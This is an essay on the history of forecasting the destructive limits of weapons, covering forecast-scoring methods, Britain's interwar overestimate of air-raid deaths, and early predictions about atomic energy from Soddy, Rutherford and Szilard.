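# Forecasting the Limits of Dangerous Technologies: The Record of Predictions about Weapons and Its Lessons for AI

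## What it means to forecast the limit of a weapon

For about a century, scientists, military staffs and governments have tried to estimate the destructive potential of new technologies before anyone had used them, and sometimes before anyone had built them. They have done this for bombers, atomic and hydrogen bombs, biological weapons and, in recent years, artificial intelligence (AI). Many of the estimates were far too low or far too high. The best-known cases are not a representative sample, though, because people retell spectacular errors more often than accurate forecasts.

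The question "how bad could it get?" can be about what physics allows, what a laboratory can build in five years, or how many people will die in a future war. A forecaster can be right about one of these and badly wrong about another, so judging the record takes some care.

### Three questions about one weapon

The *physical limit* is the most that the laws of nature allow a technology to do. The *engineering limit* is the most that people can build with the knowledge, materials and money of a given time. *Realised harm* is the damage the technology actually does, which also depends on how people use it, defend against it and adapt to it. The physical limit is fixed, though estimates of it can change. The engineering limit usually rises over time, but realised harm can fall even while the engineering limit is rising.

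The *yield* of a nuclear explosion is the energy it releases, given as the weight of TNT (a common military explosive) that would release the same amount. A kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT, set by convention at a trillion calories, or about 4.2 trillion joules. A megaton is a thousand kilotons. The bomb that destroyed Hiroshima in 1945 had a yield of roughly 15 kilotons. States have defined the kiloton slightly differently, but the differences are small compared with errors of a factor of ten or a hundred.

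Suppose a committee has to assess a hypothetical bomb that uses a new explosive material. Its first forecast is that a bomb that fits in an aircraft can never yield more than 50 kilotons, because the material holds no more energy than that. Its second is that engineers will reach 5 kilotons within ten years. Its third is that a 5-kiloton bomb dropped on a city of a million people will kill 100,000. Ten years later, engineers have reached 20 kilotons, and an enemy has dropped a bomb of that size on a city that had dug shelters and evacuated most of its people, killing 10,000.

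| Question | Forecast | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical limit | At most 50 kilotons | Largest explosion 20 kilotons | No conflict so far |
| Engineering limit after ten years | 5 kilotons | 20 kilotons | Four times too low |
| Realised harm from one bomb | 100,000 dead | 10,000 dead | Ten times too high |

The committee overestimated the death toll and underestimated the yield, so it can seem alarmist or complacent depending on which error people remember. It expected 20,000 deaths per kiloton and the city suffered 500, which made that estimate forty times too high, but the low yield estimate partly offset this error in the forecast of total deaths. With slightly different numbers, the two errors would have cancelled and the committee would have looked very accurate. The forecast left out the shelters and the evacuation, which affected the outcome. Forecasters call such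 an omitted process a *missing mechanism*.

In October 1949, the General Advisory Committee (1949), a panel of scientists under J. Robert Oppenheimer that advised the US Atomic Energy Commission, reported on whether to build the hydrogen bomb, then called the "super". Such a bomb uses an ordinary atomic (fission) bomb to ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. The committee saw no physical limit on its power. Once designers had solved the problem of ignition, they could keep adding deuterium, which was cheap, and the energy would grow in proportion. The only limit was the one "imposed by requirements of delivery", which is an engineering limit. For a bomb carried by aircraft, the committee repeated the general estimate of some hundreds of times the power of existing bombs. A bomb carried by ship or submarine would not have even that limit. Most members also thought it by no means certain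 that anyone could develop the weapon at all, a doubt about engineering that was consistent with seeing no physical limit.

The majority's figures for damage also show that the area a bomb damages grows more slowly than its energy. The majority wrote that a bomb with 100 to 1,000 times the energy would damage 20 to 100 times the area. Geometry gives nearly the same numbers. A blast spreads through a volume, so the radius of damage grows roughly with the cube root of the energy, and the area on the ground grows with the square of that radius. A bomb with 100 times the energy therefore damages about 22 times the area, and one with 1,000 times the energy damages 100 times the area. A forecaster who correctly predicted the 1,000-fold increase in energy, but assumed that damage grows in proportion to energy, would overstate the area tenfold.

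### Point forecasts, ranges and probabilities

A *point forecast* is a single number, such as 5 kilotons. A *range* comes with a level of confidence, such as 80% confidence that the yield will be between 2 and 30 kilotons. A *probability* is the estimated chance of an event, as when the General Advisory Committee gave "an imaginative and concerted attack on the problem" a better than even chance of producing the hydrogen bomb within five years. The fullest form is a *distribution*, which spreads probability over all possible values.

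Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, argue that point forecasts are of little use unless they are very accurate, and can be dangerous when uncertainty is large and people take them too seriously. To find out how wide a forecast's range should be, they took price records for 53 technologies, used a simple rule to forecast later prices from successive past dates, and compared the forecasts with the actual prices. In their model, each year's unexpected price change has a lasting effect, so uncertainty accumulates and the range must widen with every additional year forecast.

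### Measuring a miss

The *error ratio* is the outcome divided by the forecast. The forecast was too low if the ratio is above 1 and too high if it is below 1. The invented committee had an error ratio of 4 on yield and 0.1 on deaths.

Ratios suit weapons forecasts because the quantities span several factors of ten. Plain differences do not work because a miss of 10 kilotons is trivial for a forecast of 10 megatons but large for a forecast of 5 kilotons. Percentage errors adjust for scale, but *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) explains that they change when the forecast and outcome are swapped. If the forecast is 10 kilotons and the outcome is 1,000, the error is 99% of the outcome. If the forecast is 1,000 kilotons and the outcome is 10, the error is 9,900%, though both forecasts are wrong by a factor of a hundred. The measure therefore favours people who guess low, and someone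 who always forecasts zero never has an error above 100%. A "symmetric" version of the percentage penalises underestimates more than overestimates.

The two misses have error ratios of 100 and 1/100. On a logarithmic scale, where every factor of ten covers the same distance, they lie two steps above and two steps below a perfect forecast. Farmer and Lafond also work with logarithms, which lets them analyze coal, whose price has stayed within a factor of about three over 150 years, alongside solar modules, whose price per watt fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013. According to earlier work by Cooper, which they cite, forecasters underestimated the cost of American nuclear power for several decades, with an error ratio of roughly 3. Bad luck is an unlikely explanation for an error that lasted so long.

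The error ratio is undefined when a forecaster says that something will never happen, because that is in effect a forecast of zero and the ratio divides by the forecast. Averaging the ratios can also hide errors. On a logarithmic scale, ratios of 10 and 0.1 average to 1, the score of a perfect forecast, although both forecasts were off by a factor of ten.

### Calibration

*Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and results. Events that a forecaster calls 80% likely should happen about 80% of the time. Ranges can be checked by counting how often they contain the outcome. *Simple Macroeconomic Forecast Distributions for the G7 Economies* (2024) applies this check to economic forecasts, where an 80% range should, over time, contain roughly 80% of the outcomes.

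If an analyst gives 80% ranges for ten quantities and only five of the ranges contain the outcome, the analyst was too sure, because good calibration would have meant about eight. If the errors follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, ranges that contain half the outcomes must be made about 1.9 times as wide on that scale to contain 80%. A range that ran from a third of the central estimate to three times that estimate should have run from about an eighth to eight times.

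Ten ranges are a small sample, however. A forecaster whose ranges each have an 80% chance of containing the outcome will still get five or fewer right about 3% of the time. Among thirty such forecasters, about one on average would look this bad by luck, and a collection of famous failures might well include that person. The 3% also assumes that the ten outcomes are independent. If all ten ranges concern the same war, one mechanism the forecaster overlooked can cause five misses at once. Five outcomes above their ranges would suggest that the forecaster's estimates were too low, whereas misses on both sides would suggest that the ranges were too narrow.

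Real forecasters often do worse than the invented analyst. In *Managerial Miscalibration*, Ben-David, Graham and Harvey collected more than 13,300 forecasts of stock-market returns from company executives over ten years. The executives' 80% ranges contained the actual return only 36% of the time. In a follow-up, *The Persistence of Miscalibration*, Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues found that chief financial officers' forecasts were not systematically too high or too low, but their ranges were far too narrow. After an outcome fell outside their range, the officers widened the next one considerably, but not enough. This fault, called overprecision, is not limited to finance. Soll, Palley and colleagues note in *Overconfidence in probability distributions* that people's 90% ranges contain the truth as little as 50% of the time. The financial officers could learn from repeated outcomes, whereas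 someone who forecasts the effects of a new weapon may see one outcome in a career or none.

Calibration alone is easy to fake. A reader commenting on *The case for overconfidence is overstated*, an essay on the internet forum LessWrong, describes how to get exactly nine of ten 90% ranges right by giving nine that run from zero to infinity and a tenth that is absurd. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) points out that even without cheating, a forecaster who always gives a huge, vague range can be well calibrated and almost useless. Statisticians therefore also look at *sharpness*, or how narrow the ranges are, and try to make forecasts as sharp as calibration permits.

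The interval score, which the G7 study uses, rewards ranges that are narrow and contain the outcome. For an 80% range, the score is the width of the range plus, if the outcome falls outside it, ten times the distance by which the range missed. Lower is better. Measured in factors of ten, a range of 1 to 100 kilotons has a width of 2, and a range of 5 to 20 kilotons has a width of about 0.6. If the outcome is 10 kilotons, both ranges contain it, so each score equals the width and the narrow range does better. If the outcome is 50 kilotons, the narrow range scores about 4.6, which is worse than the wide range's 2.

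### Why a limit is harder to score than a date

The General Advisory Committee gave the weapon a "better than even" chance of being produced "within five years", so on 30 October 1954 anyone could check whether it existed. A single result would not settle whether the probability was right, since either outcome is compatible with it, but a few dozen dated forecasts of this kind would give a fair picture of a forecaster's calibration.

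A forecast that a weapon "cannot exceed X" has no end date. It can be refuted by a larger explosion but never confirmed, however many years pass without one. In the invented case, the committee claimed a ceiling of 50 kilotons, and nobody has gone above 20. The ceiling may be real, engineers may not yet have found a way to exceed it, or their government may see no use for a bigger bomb and have told them to stop. The record so far would look the same in each case. It would also be a mistake to divide 20 by 50 and conclude that the committee overestimated the bomb, because the committee never said that anyone would build a 50-kiloton bomb.

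Such a forecast must therefore be judged mainly by its reasoning. An *upper-bound argument* is a calculation or other reasoning meant to show that an outcome cannot exceed a stated size. Testing one involves asking which processes its author considered, how much margin remains, and whether anyone competent has tried to find a way past it. Ten serious attempts that fail to exceed the bound are better evidence for it than fifty years in which nobody tried. A bound can also be too loose to be useful. "No bomb will ever release more energy than the Sun" is safe from refutation, but it gives a civil-defence planner almost no help.

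### Worst cases and best estimates

Emergency planners often write down numbers they do not expect to see. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), the public version of an official security assessment, is based on reasonable worst-case scenarios. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines these as "the worst plausible version of a risk, after excluding highly unlikely extremes". The Cabinet Office wrote of an earlier edition that such scenarios are "not a prediction of what is most likely to happen", and UKHSA, the country's health security agency, gives the same warning about its own scenarios.

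The register's pandemic scenario assumes that half the population falls ill. Planners assess risks without malicious intent over five years, and deliberate attacks over only two because those threats change faster. They give the pandemic scenario a 5–25% likelihood, which makes five years without such a pandemic more likely, so the figure of one half is not a best estimate. It is not an upper bound either, because the UK government says the true share could be higher or lower.

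Now suppose that a pandemic does come and 20% of people fall ill. The error ratio is 0.4, but it would be unfair to say that the planners exaggerated by a factor of two and a half, because they chose the figure to help hospitals and employers prepare for a bad outcome. Such a figure should be too high most of the time. A proper test would take many scenarios, compare how often the events occur with the likelihoods the planners gave, and count how often the outcome is worse than the scenario. If that happened often, it would be strong evidence that the planners set their figures too low.

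A forecaster who offered a figure as the probable outcome cannot later excuse it as a worst case. If a minister repeats the planners' worst-case figure as the number of casualties to expect, the minister has made a new forecast, and it is fair to score it as one.

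## Air raids on British cities: the forecast of 600,000 dead

In 1937 the Committee of Imperial Defence, which coordinated Britain's war planning, assumed that German bombers would attack for sixty days, killing 600,000 people and injuring 1.2 million. In nearly six years of war, bombs and missiles killed about 60,000 civilians in Britain. The forecast is unusually easy to study because Richard Titmuss, the official historian of Britain's wartime social services, traced its reasoning through thousands of government papers to a few nights of air raids in the First World War.

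### Sixteen raids and a multiplier

The planners multiplied the weight of bombs that Germany might drop by the number of casualties, dead and injured together, that they expected from each ton. *The Expected Attack*, the first chapter of Titmuss's history *Problems of Social Policy* (1950), traces the casualty rate to the eighteen German aeroplane raids on London in 1917–18. The sixteen night raids caused 1,088 casualties, and the Air Staff, the planners of the Royal Air Force, estimated that the raiders had dropped 21 tons of bombs. That makes 52 casualties a ton, which the Air Staff rounded to 50 in 1924. It considered this rate "fair to assume" for densely populated areas, and expected a third of the casualties to die.

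The Air Staff could have defended a higher ratio from the same war than the one it chose. Two daylight raids on London had caused 121 casualties per ton of bombs, while the figure for the whole country was 16. In 1924 the planners expected three-quarters of the bombs to fall by day, so an average weighted that way would have been about 104.

The number was still unreliable. Titmuss points out in his second chapter, *The Expected Consequences*, that British anti-aircraft shells caused 130 of the casualties and a rush into an East End shelter caused another 28. The official history of the air war put the tonnage at about 24.5, which lowers the rate to 45 casualties per ton. Two raids caused over 40% of the casualties. *Air-raid casualties in the First World War* (Jones, 2015) describes one bomb that hit Odhams printing works, where people were sheltering in the basement. It killed 38 people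 and injured 85.

These faults explain only part of the later error. Excluding the 158 casualties from shells and the crush, and using the higher tonnage, still gives a rate of 38 a ton, about twice what London suffered in 1940–41. The two worst raids, which involved seven and a half tons of bombs, had only a moderately higher casualty rate than the other fourteen, about 58 a ton against about 48 on the Air Staff's tonnage. A bigger weakness was extrapolating from 21 tons to tens of thousands. Titmuss objects that no fixed rate could hold over such a range, because a city under heavy attack empties as people die, go to hospital or leave, so later bombs fall on fewer people per acre.

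By 1937 most senior officials in the civil departments no longer knew where the multiplier came from, but they kept using it. The Ministry of Health could not dispute the Air Staff's figures. Experiments on high-explosive bombs might have corrected them, but the government had been unwilling to pay for any.

### More bombs, same multiplier

Meanwhile, the expected weight of attack kept rising. The last column of the table below applies the multiplier of 50 to each estimate Titmuss reports.

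| Year of estimate | Expected weight of bombs | Casualties at 50 a ton |
|---|---|---|
| 1924 | 100 tons on the first day, falling to 50 a day | 5,000 on the first day |
| 1934 | At most 150 tons a day | 7,500 a day |
| 1937 | 644 tons a day | 32,200 a day |
| 1937, extreme case | 3,500 tons on the first day | 175,000 on the first day |
| 1939 | 700 tons a day for a fortnight | 35,000 a day |

The figure of 644 tons came from a series of assumptions about the German air force in April 1939. The Air Staff estimated that it had 1,710 bombers, which could drop 2,250 tons a day. The Air Staff subtracted a third for attacks on France, then made further deductions for fighters, ground defences, bad weather and wear. The figure of 3,500 tons had a weaker basis. The Air Staff reached it by making a special allowance for a German love of the "Kolossal", although that total was over one and a half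 times the daily capacity it had calculated for the whole bomber force.

At 50 casualties per ton of bombs, the committee's 1.8 million casualties correspond to 36,000 tons in sixty days, or 600 tons a day, close to the Air Staff's figure of 644. Other departments made similar calculations. The Ministry of Health estimated that it would need between 1 million and 2.8 million hospital beds. The Home Office considered mass burials in lime because coffins would have required 20 million square feet of timber a month.

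In March 1938, during the Spanish Civil War, 42 tons of bombs on Barcelona caused 3,000 casualties, including 1,000 deaths, according to reports that reached London. The Home Office's Air Raid Precautions Department therefore raised its multiplier to 72 casualties per ton. About six months after it began using this figure, it received data for almost the whole war, in which 730 tons of bombs had killed 3.5 people and injured 13.7 per ton. The total of 17.2 casualties per ton was less than a quarter of the department's figure. Titmuss could not establish from the files whether all the planners concerned saw the lower figure, or what they thought of it.

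Outsiders made the same mistake. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane had been under fire in Spain and thought the government's precautions inadequate. In *A.R.P.*, his book on air-raid precautions, Haldane (1938) calculated 12 deaths per ton of bombs from the aeroplane raids on England in 1917–18 and 32 from the March 1938 raids on Barcelona. He knew that Barcelona had few defences and was crowded with refugees, so he settled on 20. He called this "rather a low figure", but it was higher than the 17 implied by the Air Staff's multiplier.

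### The bomber and the gas bomb

In November 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former prime minister then serving in the coalition government, told the House of Commons that "the bomber will always get through". This was a claim about defences, though people remember it as a prophecy of mass death. It was nearly right about night raids, since German bombers reached London on all but one of 76 consecutive nights in the autumn of 1940. The forecast of 600,000 dead also depended on assumptions about how many tons of bombs the aircraft would carry and how many people each ton would kill.

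Many people feared a "knock-out blow", a sudden attack that would force Britain to surrender within days or weeks (*Facing Armageddon*, a post on the air-warfare history blog Airminded). Poison gas was central to these fears. The government issued 38 million gas masks in autumn 1938 (Jones, 2016, *Air raids and the crowd*). The Air Raid Precautions Department assumed that a quarter of the bomb tonnage might be gas, though it doubted whether Germany would use any.

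Lord Halsbury had claimed that one gas bomb on Piccadilly Circus would kill everyone between the Thames and Regent's Park. Haldane disputed this by citing an industrial accident. In May 1928 a tank holding 11 tons of phosgene, a lethal gas, burst without warning in the Hamburg docks on a warm day, while people were outdoors playing football and rowing. The cloud caused casualties up to six miles away, but only 300 people went to hospital and ten died. Haldane estimated that the same load of high explosive would have caused at least 600 casualties and killed a far larger share of them.

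Haldane calculated from phosgene's toxicity that three-quarters of a ton could in principle poison a layer of air twelve feet deep over nearly half a square mile. But wind disperses the gas, and it seeps only slowly into houses, so he thought that killing people indoors would take at least ten times as much. He expected no large gas attacks on British towns, and none came, though Germany may have held back for other reasons, such as fear of retaliation.

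### Where the error lay

In the chapter *Arithmetic of Stress*, where he compares the forecast with the outcome, Titmuss counts about 60,000 civilians killed in Britain, 86,000 seriously injured and 149,000 slightly injured. Night raids on large cities caused 15 to 20 casualties per ton of bombs, including four or five deaths. The Barcelona average of 17.2 casualties per ton would have been an excellent forecast. The countrywide figure of 16 from the First World War would also have been excellent, though partly by luck, because it includes bombs that fell outside the cities.

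The error in total deaths can be split into an error in tonnage and an error in deaths per ton.

| Quantity | Forecast for 60 days | Outcome for the whole war | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tons of bombs | 36,000 | 71,000 | 2 |
| Deaths per ton | 17 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Deaths | 600,000 | 60,000 | 0.1 |

Germany dropped about twice as many tons of bombs over the whole war as the planners had expected in sixty days. The forecast was therefore too high because of the assumed number of deaths per ton, which was wrong by a larger factor than the predicted death toll. The actual rate of 0.85 deaths per ton is lower than the four or five in large cities because it includes all the bombs that fell elsewhere.

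The forecast also overstated the pace of the killing, implying 10,000 deaths a day. In September 1940, when the heavy raids on London began, bombs killed about 6,700 people in Britain, or about 220 a day, one forty-fifth of the forecast rate. The lower death rate per ton in cities explains a factor of just under four. The remaining factor of about twelve must come mostly from the smaller weight of bombs falling on towns. Titmuss attributes the inflated totals chiefly to the casualty rate, and he is right for the war as a whole, but the error in tonnage was larger for the pace of the killing, on which the idea of a knock-out blow depended.

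Airminded's *The expected holocaust* compares the predicted attack with the actual war, using more pessimistic official figures, including the 3,500 tons of bombs on the first day, and counting deaths and serious injuries together. On that basis, the predicted attack was about 100 times as intense as the worst month of the war and would have caused about ten times as many deaths and serious injuries as the whole war.

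The tonnage figures are uncertain. According to *Weight of Bombs dropped on the United Kingdom during 1939–45*, an appendix to Titmuss's history, the nationwide bomb census began only in September 1941, after the heaviest raids. British officials estimated that 8,200 tons had fallen on the London region by the end of that year. German records, summarised in *Tons of High Explosive aimed at United Kingdom Cities*, show 18,800 tons aimed at London in 71 major night raids. Many of those bombs must have missed, but if they had all landed in the region, the true casualty rate per ton there would be less than half of Titmuss's figure, and the planners' multiplier would be an even larger overestimate.

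Errors in the two halves of a forecast can cancel, as they nearly did for the invented committee in the previous section. In June 1940, for example, the scientists J. D. Bernal and F. Garwood estimated what 500 bombers would do to Coventry. A government publication of 1947 said that the raid on the city that November had "exactly confirmed" their figures. But Titmuss found that only 330 bombers took part, and that they dropped half the bombs Bernal and Garwood had assumed. If the damage did match their estimate, each ton did about twice as much as they had predicted.

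### The panic that planners expected

In 1938 a committee of eminent London psychiatrists warned the Ministry of Health that mental casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one. Applied to the official casualty estimates, this ratio meant 3 to 4 million cases of acute panic, hysteria and other neurotic conditions in the first six months. The psychiatrists were multiplying a figure that was already far too high. Officials were somewhat less gloomy, but they discussed bringing in 17,000 soldiers and 20,000 reserve constables to control the expected flight from London.

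The evidence behind these fears was thin. Up to 300,000 Londoners had sheltered in Underground stations on a single night in 1918, and the Committee of Imperial Defence took this as a sign of weak resolve, although sheltering from a raid was sensible. The psychiatrists based their predictions on soldiers of the First World War, sometimes only on those who had broken down, and reasoned that civilians, who lacked military discipline, would do worse. In May 1939 a professor of psychiatry from Barcelona told the ministry that he had seen no marked increase in acute neuroses there.

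The predicted psychological collapse did not happen. *War on fear* (Burney, 2012) describes how emergency stations for mental casualties closed for lack of patients. Titmuss reports in *Argument of Strain* that fewer people with neurotic illness attended hospitals and clinics during the raids. In a sample of over 28,000 clinic cases from 1940–42, psychiatrists connected only about 3% with air raids. Suicide among women also fell, but this is weak evidence about the effects of bombing, because suicide rates had fallen during the First World War even in neutral Sweden and Switzerland.

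Winston Churchill predicted in 1934 that bombing would drive at least 3 or 4 million people out of London. In the year to mid-1941, Greater London's population fell by about 914,000, fewer than the 1.4 million people who had left around the outbreak of war, before any bombs fell.

The amount of distress that went unrecorded is still disputed. Tom Harrisson, a founder of the social research organisation Mass-Observation, argued in 1941 that traumatised people were taking to their beds and avoiding doctors. Jones cites physicians who saw more indigestion and other bodily complaints, which may have been symptoms of distress. Croft (2016), in a thesis on wartime mental health, finds that doctors disagreed about how much civilian neurosis there was, and that official policy helped create the story that there was little.

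Clinic figures cannot settle whether the forecast of mass panic was right, because they miss everyone who never went to a clinic. Work attendance is a better check because it does not depend on diagnosis. Government researchers found that absence after raids tracked damage to houses, and that workers who had lost their homes for good missed about six days on average. These findings are compatible with a good deal of private suffering, but not with millions of people in acute panic.

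### Homes and fire

Officials prepared for mass burials but gave much less thought to survivors who would lose their homes. One ton of high explosive on a built-up area made about 80 people homeless temporarily and another 35 permanently. Bombs drove 35 people from their homes for every civilian killed, and by June 1941 about 2.25 million people had been homeless at some point.

A government committee had predicted that at least 500,000 houses would be destroyed or damaged beyond repair in the first year. The total by May 1944 was only about 175,000. The committee was studying compensation, and its estimate did not lead to adequate plans for the people who would lose their homes. In *The Challenge of London's Homeless*, Titmuss describes how the government left them to the authorities that ran poor relief, assuming that most would stay in a rest centre for only a few hours. The Treasury refused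 for months to lend blankets for the centres.

Nineteen days after the heavy raids began, 25,000 people were living in London's rest centres, about a third of them because of unexploded bombs, real or suspected. The Air Staff had suggested in 1934 that up to half of the high-explosive tonnage might have delayed-action fuses. The actual share of unexploded bombs was around 5–10%. Planners had therefore overestimated the number of such bombs but failed to foresee how many people they would displace.

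Fire was a more serious omission. The official casualty figures covered only high explosive, with an unspecified addition for gas and incendiary bombs. Haldane had once considered incendiaries as dangerous to London as explosives, but changed his mind after learning that they had destroyed only about 23 buildings in Madrid, where explosives had destroyed hundreds. He was right to revise his opinion in response to evidence, but this evidence came from small attacks on one city. He also noted that incendiaries would be very effective against the wooden houses common in countries such as Japan.

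In July 1943 British bombers started a firestorm in Hamburg, and that week's raids killed roughly 35,000 to 40,000 people. On the night of 9–10 March 1945 American bombers burned a large part of Tokyo. Most estimates put the dead at between 80,000 and 100,000, as many as British planners had expected to lose in eight to ten days. The attackers dropped roughly 1,700 tons of bombs, so they killed about 50 people per ton, three times the rate the Air Staff had assumed. When many fires merge, deaths no longer rise in proportion to tonnage, and the same problem affects estimates of fire damage from nuclear weapons.

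The weight of attack also exceeded anything interwar planners had imagined. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (Pacific War)* (1946) gives 1,360,000 tons dropped within Germany's borders, more than seventeen times what fell on Britain. The planners had greatly overestimated the German air force of 1939–41, but they were right that bombers could kill on the scale they had forecast.

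### Did the planners have to assume the worst?

The Air Staff offered 50 casualties a ton as a fair assumption, and officials who planned from it treated the results as the numbers to expect. Titmuss defends the officials by arguing that a government preparing for air war had to consider the worst that might happen. If the figures had been meant only as worst cases, their size alone would not show bad judgement. Even then, a high forecast of deaths did not help people who needed blankets and a new home, because planning for the worst in housing required a separate estimate.

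A second defence of the forecast is that it helped prevent the deaths it predicted, because it led the government to evacuate children and provide shelters. Dispersal certainly mattered, since casualties in the London region in early 1941 ranged from 2.9 per ton of bombs in the most thinly populated areas to about 20 in the densest.

Figures in *Argument of Strain* allow a rough estimate of the effect of shelters. In several South London boroughs in December 1940, only about half of the people with a shelter close by used it. The Ministry of Home Security calculated that full use would have halved deaths and serious injuries from 250-kilogram bombs. Together, these figures imply that people in shelters faced about a third of the risk of those outside. Some 40% of Londoners slept in a shelter of some kind that November, so shelters may have cut casualties by about a quarter. If evacuation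 had also removed a quarter of the people from the target areas, which is a generous assumption, the rate without either measure would have been about 27 to 36 casualties a ton instead of 15 to 20.

That is many lives saved, but not enough to bring the rate up to 50. The comparison also favors the planners, because their multiplier came from the raids of 1917–18, when Londoners had sheltered in large numbers.

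Timing may have mattered more. The planners feared a massive attack on the first day of war, but Londoners had a year to prepare and then a summer of lighter raids before the bombing became heavy. *The expected holocaust* suggests that a sudden attack in September 1939 could have been much worse than what followed in 1940, though it probably would not have knocked Britain out of the war. Germany did not have the forces for such an attack, and it was fighting in Poland.

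## Atomic energy: from "moonshine" to a practicable bomb

Physicists who tried to judge atomic energy before the Second World War had no weapon to study and, until December 1938, knew of no process that could power one. The planners who forecast air raids had more evidence, from at least a few nights of real bombing. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, dismissed talk of using atomic energy as "moonshine", twelve years before American aircraft destroyed two Japanese cities with atomic bombs.

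Many of those who doubted that atomic energy could be put to use had good reasons, and the optimists did not foresee the process that made the bomb possible either. This complicates the common use of the story as a warning against experts who say "never".

### A store of energy without a trigger

Physicists learned early in the twentieth century that radioactive atoms hold an enormous store of energy. In 1904 the chemist Frederick Soddy, who had studied radioactivity with Rutherford in Montreal, lectured on radium to British army engineers. He told them that whoever learned to control the release of this energy "would possess a weapon by which he could destroy the earth" (quoted in *Mystery of the Atom*, National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2014).

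*Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens 1986), which follows four decades of expert opinion on the subject, reports that Soddy also pointed out a difference between radioactive materials and chemical explosives in the same period. When one radioactive atom breaks up, it does not make the next one break up. Without some way to spread the reaction, the energy is released over thousands or millions of years.

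Early estimates of the energy stored in atoms were quite good. In 1919 the engineer Charles Parsons put radium's energy at 2.5 million times that of the same weight of TNT. Uranium fission, then unknown, releases roughly 20 million times as much as TNT. Forecasts of when anyone would tap this energy were much vaguer. The Russian mineralogist Vladimir Vernadsky wrote in 1922 that it might happen soon or in a century, but that it was inevitable. In 1924 J. B. S. Haldane expected that people would travel to the moon first.

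Some scientists argued that atomic energy would never be harnessed. Rutherford wrote to a friend in 1922 that if atomic disintegration were feasible, "it should have happened long ago on this ancient planet". This argument sets an upper bound only on what materials do as they occur in nature. Engineers can purify and assemble them in ways that do not occur in the ground. The physicist Otto Frisch made the same mistake in 1939, when he briefly concluded from the existence of uranium deposits that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction.

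The American physicist Robert Millikan had a more technical argument. Measurements of atomic weights showed that only the heavy elements, which make up less than 1% of all matter, would release energy by breaking up. The rest, he said in 1928, was already in its most stable state. Badash and colleagues point out, however, that light elements can release energy by joining together, and that even 1% of the minable crust is a very large amount of material.

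### What Rutherford said in 1933

In 1932 John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, working in Rutherford's laboratory in Cambridge, fired protons (the nuclei of hydrogen atoms) at lithium and split some of its nuclei in two. Each split released about 17 million electronvolts of energy, far more than the proton had carried. Newspapers began to write about limitless power.

But only about one proton in 100 million caused a reaction, Rutherford said in a 1936 lecture. If each proton carries a million electronvolts, the experimenter uses about six million times as much energy as the reactions release.

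Rutherford addressed the British Association for the Advancement of Science in Leicester on 11 September 1933, and press reports of his words differed. The New York Times, as quoted by Badash and colleagues, reported him as saying that anyone who thought we could use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge" was talking moonshine. The newspaper's front-page headline also kept the words "at Present", according to a Rare Newspapers listing, *Ernest Rutherford... nuclear physics*.

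Other reports dropped the qualification. The London Times, as quoted in *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a physics blog post, reported that Rutherford called the proton method "very poor and inefficient" and dismissed anyone who looked to the transformation of atoms for power. *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), in the journal Nature, called such expectations "the merest moonshine". *Splitting the Atom* (1933), in New Zealand's Ashburton Guardian, said experiments had "proved" the hopes to be moonshine.

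None of these is a full transcript, so Rutherford may not have spoken the qualifying words, but he probably did, because they fit what he said on other occasions. In 1914 he said that controlling radioactive decay "does not at present seem at all promising", and in his 1936 lecture he said that slow neutrons opened new possibilities. Even Nature's blunt report includes the prediction that the neutron will be a very powerful weapon of research.

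The physicist Edward Teller remembered a much harsher talk. He told Web of Stories, which records scientists' recollections, that Rutherford had spent twenty minutes or more calling people who believed in nuclear energy fools and saying it would never happen. Nature, by contrast, describes a review of 25 years of research that contained one word of warning about power. Teller was speaking decades later and placed the talk at an American meeting, so the reports from 1933 deserve more weight.

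Rutherford's forecast, including its qualification, was about an engineering limit. It was correct, since firing protons at lithium has not become a source of power. Readers who remembered only "moonshine" took it as a claim about a physical limit, and that claim was badly wrong.

### Did Rutherford hide what he believed?

The historian John Jenkin argues that Rutherford took the prospect more seriously in private. In a passage quoted in *Advent calendar #23*, he suggests that Rutherford's later denials were "a quite deliberate policy" to disguise and postpone a terrible new weapon.

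Some evidence supports this. In 1916 Rutherford said publicly that he hoped nobody would learn to release the energy until people had learned to live in peace. Around 1930 he suggested to Maurice Hankey, secretary of the Committee of Imperial Defence, that experiments on the nucleus might one day matter to the country's defence. Hankey took this seriously, but Badash and colleagues find it hard to tell whether Rutherford was revealing a real suspicion or just chatting.

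The case that Rutherford deliberately deceived the public about atomic energy is weak, although he seems to have thought that something might come of the nucleus one day. Some of his private words do not fit that theory. His 1922 letter, in which he said he slept soundly, was as dismissive as anything he said in public, though he wrote it ten years before the discovery of the neutron. He also showed irritation in private when a visitor proposed a chain reaction. And if he had been concealing the possibility, he would have had little reason to tell a lecture audience in 1936 that slow neutrons were the promising route.

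### Szilard's idea and the missing element

The visitor was Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany in 1933. Rutherford's remark annoyed him. By his own account, he was crossing a London street that September when he thought of a way round the problem. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a large enough mass of it could sustain a *chain reaction*, in which each reaction sets off the next.

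Neutrons suit this purpose because they have no electric charge, so nuclei do not repel them. One neutron leads to two, two lead to four, and after twenty steps there are about a million. The experimenter no longer has to supply every particle that hits a nucleus, which was the difficulty with protons.

But Rutherford probably rejected a different scheme. According to Badash and colleagues, Szilard proposed a chain in which alpha particles (helium nuclei) would knock protons out of light elements, and the protons would split lithium into more alpha particles. Rutherford knew how rarely such collisions succeed. Szilard told Teller that he had been "thrown out of Rutherford's office", and Badash and colleagues suggest that this may have led him to turn from charged particles to neutrons. If so, he had the neutron idea later than he remembered.

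Szilard applied for a patent on neutron chain reactions in 1934 and assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. The patent does not describe a bomb, and the device in it would not have worked as a reactor. One example passes neutrons back and forth between carbon and beryllium and relies on a double neutron, a particle nobody had observed. Each reaction in that chain causes only one more, so the chain cannot grow. In another, beryllium absorbs one neutron and emits two, but that reaction consumes energy.

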